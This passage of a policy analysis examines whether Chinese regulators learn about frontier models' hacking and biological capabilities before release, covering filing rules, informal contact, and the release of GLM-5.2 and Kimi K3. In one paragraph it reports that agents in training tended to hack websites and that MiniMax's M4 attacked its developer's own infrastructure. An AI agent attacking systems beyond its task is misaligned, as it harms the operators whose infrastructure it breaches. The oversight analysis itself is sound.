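TC260 is the strongest of these connections. On 20 March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and representatives of the national cybersecurity emergency team and a police research institute, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou also co-wrote the lab's February report. Some of the people who write China's AI safety standards therefore know how to test a model for hacking ability and what the tests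 have found.

General findings therefore probably reach the CAC, which works closely with TC260. It is much less likely that anyone sends the CAC a file on a particular model before launch, since the Shanghai lab chose models that were already available. The group's influence will show first in standards. At its first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", but the priorities that TC260 published a few days later were broader: grading the security of AI applications, agents, guardrails, data protection and AI that imitates people. Work on any of these could come to include capability tests but doesn't have to.

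State bodies reacted quickly to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, but only once people were using it. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and the cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a guide that became popular online. TC260 then drafted advice on how to install, use and remove the software safely. Warnings and advice work reasonably well for a flaw that users can patch or a setting they can change, but they would do little about a published model that can find new vulnerabilities for attackers.

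The United States has a voluntary arrangement for earlier access, in which companies decide which models to share and how much time to allow. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's testing institute, which later became CAISI, try major new models before and after their release. The British institute lists joint tests before deployment of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 (AISI). The July 2026 comparison with K3 suggests that cooperation continued, because the testers could use American models with safeguards that ordinary customers can't switch off, but it doesn't show that they had seen each of those models before its release.

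American testers can look directly for dangerous capabilities, but the voluntary agreements give them no power to stop a launch. The CAC has that power and can keep a chatbot offline for months, but the known Chinese tests are mostly about what the chatbot says. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's rules for frontier models don't require regular red teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

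Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track where they spread. They propose a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on common tests, with stricter treatment for models that would pose a serious threat if misused, according to AI Safety in China. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly. They made the proposal several months before Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on the British tests.

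## Contact between regulators and developers outside filing

Officials can also learn about a model by asking the company that built it. Nobody publishes a record of these conversations, so the evidence comes mostly from visitors to Chinese labs, foreign specialists and anonymous sources. Contact seems to be frequent, but there is little evidence that anyone discusses what a model can do in biology or cyber operations.

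### How often they talk

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave the most specific account of this contact on a ChinaTalk podcast in July 2026. He said the CAC was "constantly touching base" with companies and that, at least "a year or two ago", it called in their policy staff for weekly meetings. The only meeting he described, which he had heard about from someone else, took place around the time of the Hollywood writers' strikes, which began in 2023. The CAC used it to hear companies' views on AI and labour, not to discuss what models can do.

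The host of another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, heard of even closer contact on a two-week trip to China that month. In *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he reports that companies seemed to talk to regulators at least weekly, and some employees perhaps daily. His account is secondhand, and he had agreed not to identify anyone he met. He also doubted that company staff would have complained to him about their regulators.

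He could not find out what makes the CAC repeat its full review for a new model. It seemed to him that companies and officials were in such close contact that smaller updates didn't need a full review. If so, informal contact matters most when a company releases a stronger version of a model that already has a filing, because the written rules are weakest in that case.

Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a nine-day visit in 2026 to DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and other companies. An unnamed person told the writer in a late-night conversation that the CAC was taking a relatively hands-off approach so that the industry could develop. This is a single remark, and the writer warns that people at the labs were trying to make a good impression. Even if it is accurate, regulators could still be in frequent contact with developers while asking little of them.

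The writer also concluded that the major labs sided with the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, but needed the CAC's permission to operate their models in China. Companies seemed to be doing as much as they could before they got "a tap on the shoulder". This dependence probably gives the CAC more influence than its formal powers give it. It could also make a company reluctant to volunteer bad news to an agency that can delay its next chatbot.

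Sheehan thought it would be "very bold and self-destructive" for a Chinese company to release a major model without telling the CAC first. On the same podcast, Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, claimed that no Chinese company had ever skipped the advance notice or the registration. That can't be true of every company, given the CAC's campaign against unfiled products, but he may have meant the leading labs. Even if those labs always give advance notice, it could be just a name and a launch date.

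### The commerce ministry's meetings

On 7 July 2026 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that the Ministry of Commerce had led a series of meetings with leading AI companies over the previous month (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, as did officials from the National Development and Reform Commission.

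The main subject was whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of the sources said the limits could apply to both closed and more open models. One said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The officials had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models. Neither the two agencies nor the three companies responded to Reuters.

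The account doesn't mention test results, any request to try a model, or the CAC. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Claude Mythos against China, so officials were thinking about AI and hacking, but the model that worried them was American. The discussion of unreleased models is more relevant, but the account doesn't make clear whether officials asked about particular models that companies were about to launch or only discussed whether future models should need permission.

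This report is well supported for an anonymous one. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that the ministry was consulting the same three companies about overseas transfers. The ministry's export control proposal in October confirmed the anonymous report's main subject. The details about the national security law and funding still rest on one person's account.

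Companies reportedly used these contacts to warn regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, lab leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models. This is consistent with the Reuters report if officials were still only discussing options, though lab leaders might not have told foreign visitors about such pressure.

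Sheehan said on the ChinaTalk podcast that the commerce ministry "isn't testing models" and had had little involvement in AI apart from export controls. He thought it might be seeking a veto over future deals, as China did when it put recommendation algorithms on its export control list before the forced sale of TikTok. If he is right, the meetings were mainly about who may own or use Chinese technology.

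Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) infers instead that Beijing wanted a role like Washington's in controlling the release of dangerous models. A US executive order of June 2026, described in the think tank Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release so that it can test their cyber capabilities. If Trivium is right, Chinese officials probably had no comparable arrangement in July.

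### Investors, investigators and the armed forces

The state can also learn about a developer by investing in it. DeepSeek has raised about 50 billion yuan from investors including the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. An investor can ask about unreleased products, but there is no report that this fund saw safety tests. DeepSeek's founder put in 20 billion yuan himself to keep control, which may limit how much outside investors can demand.

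Reuters' sources also described investigations into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control laws. According to a related Straits Times headline, China extended travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. These measures help the state keep people and technology in the country, but officials can enforce them without knowing whether a model can write an exploit.

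The nearest thing to an official demand about a dangerous capability involved MiniMax. Sheehan said in July that the company had to add safeguards against generating malicious code as a result of a CAC campaign on AI applications. The CAC evidently now sees preventing AI from helping with hacking as part of its job. But the campaign dealt with applications already in use, and safeguards make a model refuse requests without removing its ability to fulfill them.

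A draft cybercrime law from January 2026 would require AI companies to monitor for the bulk generation of malicious code and report it, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Officials would learn from these reports how people were misusing a model after its launch. The show's host did not think the law had taken effect.

The armed forces may have a separate source of information. Asia Society describes "rapid response groups", set up in 2018, that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. The think tank believes these groups give the military a direct way to track frontier AI. The groups could know more about unreleased models than the CAC does, but the published evidence shows only that they exist and have been active in several cities.

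The evidence graded in the table includes no official statement that anyone tested a named model for cyber or biological capabilities before release.

| Evidence | Type of evidence | What it suggests about knowledge before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly CAC meetings with companies (Sheehan) | Named specialist, partly second-hand | Officials have regular chances to ask about new models |
| Weekly or daily contact (The Cognitive Revolution) | Named visitor, unnamed sources | Companies may discuss smaller updates informally |
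| A hands-off CAC (Lingua Sinica) | One unnamed source | Officials may ask for little |
| Commerce ministry meetings (Reuters) | Anonymous report, partly confirmed by a later official proposal | Unreleased models came up, but no tests |
| State investment in DeepSeek (ChinaTalk) | Journalists' account | Possible access to information |
| New safeguards at MiniMax (Sheehan) | Named specialist describing an official action | None, because the applications were already in use |
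| Monitoring for malicious code (The Cognitive Revolution) | Second-hand account of an official draft | None, because it concerns use after launch |
| Military rapid response groups (Asia Society) | Think tank's inference from open sources | Possible access to information |

### Three releases and no visible review

The most direct way to look for official review is to examine the model releases. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were among the most capable open-weight models that Chinese companies released in the spring and summer of 2026.

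GLM-5.2 attracted wide attention over the weekend before 23 June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match the agentic capabilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. According to Shen (2026), it was the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks. Z.ai's meetings with the commerce ministry took place around the same time, so officials could have asked about the model, perhaps even before its release, though there is no report that they did.

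Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi Jinping spoke at the conference in Shanghai. The commerce ministry later commented publicly on American accusations that Moonshot had copied capabilities from US models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, 2026). The ministry was clearly following K3 by then, but it was answering a reporter's question about intellectual property and possible sanctions.

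Moonshot waited 11 days after launching K3 to publish its weights. Lily Ottinger, a ChinaTalk writer, thought the wait might mean labs were paying more attention to cyber risks. The wait also gave officials time to object, but Moonshot had announced the timing in advance, which suggests it wasn't waiting for an official decision.

There is even less evidence about DeepSeek V4. The published accounts say the government allowed its open release, but they describe no contact with officials about it.

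Aqib Zakaria, another ChinaTalk writer, noted that GLM-5.2 and K3 both came out seemingly without close scrutiny. Outsiders would see the same thing if officials had reviewed the models quietly and been satisfied.

### Did officials judge the releases acceptable?

Graham Webster, who edits Stanford University's DigiChina Project, draws the stronger conclusion in Tech Policy Press that officials "did not view the open distribution" of the models as an unacceptable risk. He reasons that the government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights and didn't stop these three.

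If this means that officials considered each model and judged it safe enough, the argument needs four premises:

1. The government could have stopped the releases.
2. Officials knew about them early enough to do so.
3. Officials knew enough about the models' capabilities to judge the risk.
4. Officials would have acted if they had judged the risk unacceptable.

Webster states only the first, which is also the best supported. The filing rules don't seem to cover uploads to foreign websites. But the CAC held back chatbot launches for months in 2023, and few developers would ignore a direct request from an agency they depend on.

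Officials certainly had time to stop the release of K3's weights, because Moonshot had already launched the model. They probably had some notice of the GLM-5.2 and V4 releases too, if contact is as regular as Sheehan and others describe. But no published account gives a date on which either developer told them about its model.

The evidence that officials understood the models' capabilities is much weaker. They could read the British and American cyber assessment of K3 four days before the weights came out, but it didn't cover biology. No one has reported that officials had similar results for GLM-5.2 or V4 before release.

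It is also uncertain whether officials would have acted. They would surely have tried to stop an obvious catastrophe, but each agency could easily have treated a moderate risk as another's responsibility. The CAC's tests mostly covered content, and the commerce ministry was still discussing what controls to impose. An official worried about K3 might not have known which agency should decide.

Webster's wording, that officials "did not view" K3's release as an unacceptable risk, would also be true if no official had ever considered the model's hacking ability. The stronger claim, that officials examined the model and accepted the risk, needs evidence that they examined it.

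A quiet release is weak evidence of whether officials examined a model's cyber capabilities. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they did. If they did, there is a 90 per cent chance that they let the release go ahead, because the model is still behind the American frontier. If they didn't, the release goes ahead anyway. After the release, the probability that they examined the model is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50), or about 47 per cent, which is close to the original estimate. Under these assumptions, if officials blocked a release because of the model's cyber capabilities, the observer would know that they had examined it.

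Officials may also have made a general judgement about Chinese models without examining any of these three. Webster's reasons for Beijing's tolerance fit this possibility, because an official could find them persuasive without seeing any test results. The leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, so American companies will probably encounter new dangers first. China was already vulnerable to American hackers before these models existed, and other attackers would need expertise and computing power as well as a model.

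The host of The Cognitive Revolution heard another general reason from one person, who told him that the government felt it could "put the genie back in the bottle" inside China. It could order cloud companies to stop running a dangerous model and remove copies from the Chinese internet. He thought it might even find a secret commercial service by its electricity use. But China can't do this abroad, where copies would remain available, and he worried that someone there could use one to cause a biological disaster that later reached China.

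Officials seem most likely to rely on a general judgement, because that fits both their frequent contact with developers and the lack of any reported testing. This would leave them poorly prepared for a model with an unexpected skill.

### Would a developer warn the government?

ChinaTalk's writers see no sign that officials monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. But Zakaria expects that a developer with a model as capable as Claude Mythos would probably tell regulators and seek informal approval, for fear of a crackdown if it released the model too hastily. In ChinaTalk's discussion of K3, Zakaria's colleague Irene Zhang accepts that the written rules require no biological test, but doubts that the CAC has "no idea" what models can do before they come out.

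Her view is plausible, given how often regulators and developers talk. But officials could know that a model is good at coding without knowing that it can break into a company network. On the same podcast, Zakaria said officials would learn that Moonshot's next model was unusually dangerous only if the company told them and they believed it.

Moonshot would have to know about a risk before it could flag it. Sheehan said that Chinese companies test for extreme risks far less, and with less sophistication, than American ones. After visiting Chinese labs, Ottinger had the impression that they intended to make their models only as safe as the law required, partly because they were short of computing power. She thought that relying on labs to flag cyber risks would leave everyone "in a bad spot".

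Companies may discover cyber capabilities by accident. A developer told Lingua Sinica's writer that the main challenge in training agents was to stop them from hacking websites, and MiniMax's M4 later attacked the company's own infrastructure. Accidental discovery is much less likely for biological capabilities. A model can break into a computer during training, but it can't grow a pathogen, so the company would probably have to question the model about biology to find out what it can do. Informal warnings are therefore a less reliable source of information about biological capabilities.

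A company that finds a danger in its model has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it could delay the launch while competitors catch up. But silence could hurt the company much more if someone traced a serious attack to the model and officials learned that the company had known. Large companies such as Alibaba have more reason to report because they have more business to lose.

Recent launches suggest that developers don't always try to hide cyber capabilities. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai opened a website about the flaws its models had found, including more than 1,000 that it rated critical or high in severity, according to Axios. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai had little reason to hide from the CAC an ability it was about to advertise. The website suggests that Z.ai was willing to disclose this ability,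 but it doesn't show that the company warned anyone before launch.

### Adding capability tests to filing

Officials would not have to rely on warnings if filing included capability tests. *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026) argues that China could add such tests without "new legal theory". Regulators would need new standards that define which models require review and what evidence developers must submit. Hogue-Spears suggests requiring developers to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, checking a model more strictly after a company retrains it or connects it to new tools, and setting conditions on who may use it.

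These additions would deal with some of the largest gaps in filing. A company that retrained its chatbot and made it much better at hacking would have to report the change, which no written rule clearly requires now. Officials could also approve a staged release that gives government agencies and selected companies access first.

Sheehan similarly told ChinaTalk that he expected the CAC to first "bolt cyber-related tests" onto its existing process. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their systems. Sheehan thought the Chinese government would organise its own version if a Chinese model suddenly reached Mythos's level. Xu thought a government agency, not the developer, would choose the participants in any Chinese version. The CAC's action on MiniMax's safeguards gives these forecasts some support.

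Article 17 refers to older rules under which companies assess themselves, and the official tests grew out of practice. Hogue-Spears describes the article as requiring a government security assessment before launch, which makes the existing system sound more orderly than it is.

The legal basis is also narrower than his argument suggests. New tests could cover Moonshot's chatbot, but a standard alone wouldn't clearly require the company to submit a model it only wanted to upload abroad. Regulators could close this gap through informal pressure, the proposed export controls, or a change to the Interim Measures.

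The practical difficulty may be greater, because a serious cyber test needs specialists who can tell whether a model failed for lack of ability or because the test was badly designed. Hogue-Spears shows that China has a place for such tests, but not that the CAC could run them.

### Expertise without authority

A report by the think tank Asia Society on preparing for talks between the United States and China finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The organisations that know most about testing advanced models often have no power over their release, while the agencies with that power lack the specialised skills to evaluate them.

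No Chinese agency has clear responsibility for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT have testing expertise but cannot block a launch. The CAC can block one, but its main responsibilities are online information, algorithms and data. The National Development and Reform Commission influences investment and planning but isn't primarily a technical agency. The commerce ministry can control exports, though more powerful bodies may overrule it in sensitive cases.

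The gap could affect an informal warning at every stage. Suppose Moonshot tells the CAC that its next model can complete a simulated attack on a company network. The official would have to decide whether the result is alarming, but might not know how realistic the network was or whether a better tester could get more out of the model. The Shanghai lab could help interpret the result, but it would need access to the model, which only an agency with authority could compel Moonshot to give. Several ministries might then disagree about whether to delay the launch.

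The gap is smaller in the United States in one respect, because CAISI has access to several leading developers' models through voluntary agreements. Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers have worked as closely with Chinese labs. The US Department of Energy's nuclear agency has also tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024 to see whether they could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. There is no public evidence that a Chinese agency is doing something similar, though one could be doing so in secret.

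The argument is more convincing for the public side of the Chinese government than for its security services. Asia Society itself credits the Ministry of State Security and the police with strong cyber expertise, and both have considerable authority. If given access to a model, they may be better able than the CAC to judge its hacking ability. The CAC can also find experts through the national cybersecurity emergency team and TC260's working group on AI safety if it decides it needs a cyber test.

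The gap is probably harder to close for biology. Asia Society finds that China's technical institutions don't appear to have the kind of relationships with biosecurity experts that CAISI has built. The CAC could ask its usual cybersecurity partners to check a claim about hacking, but they would not be the right people to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus.
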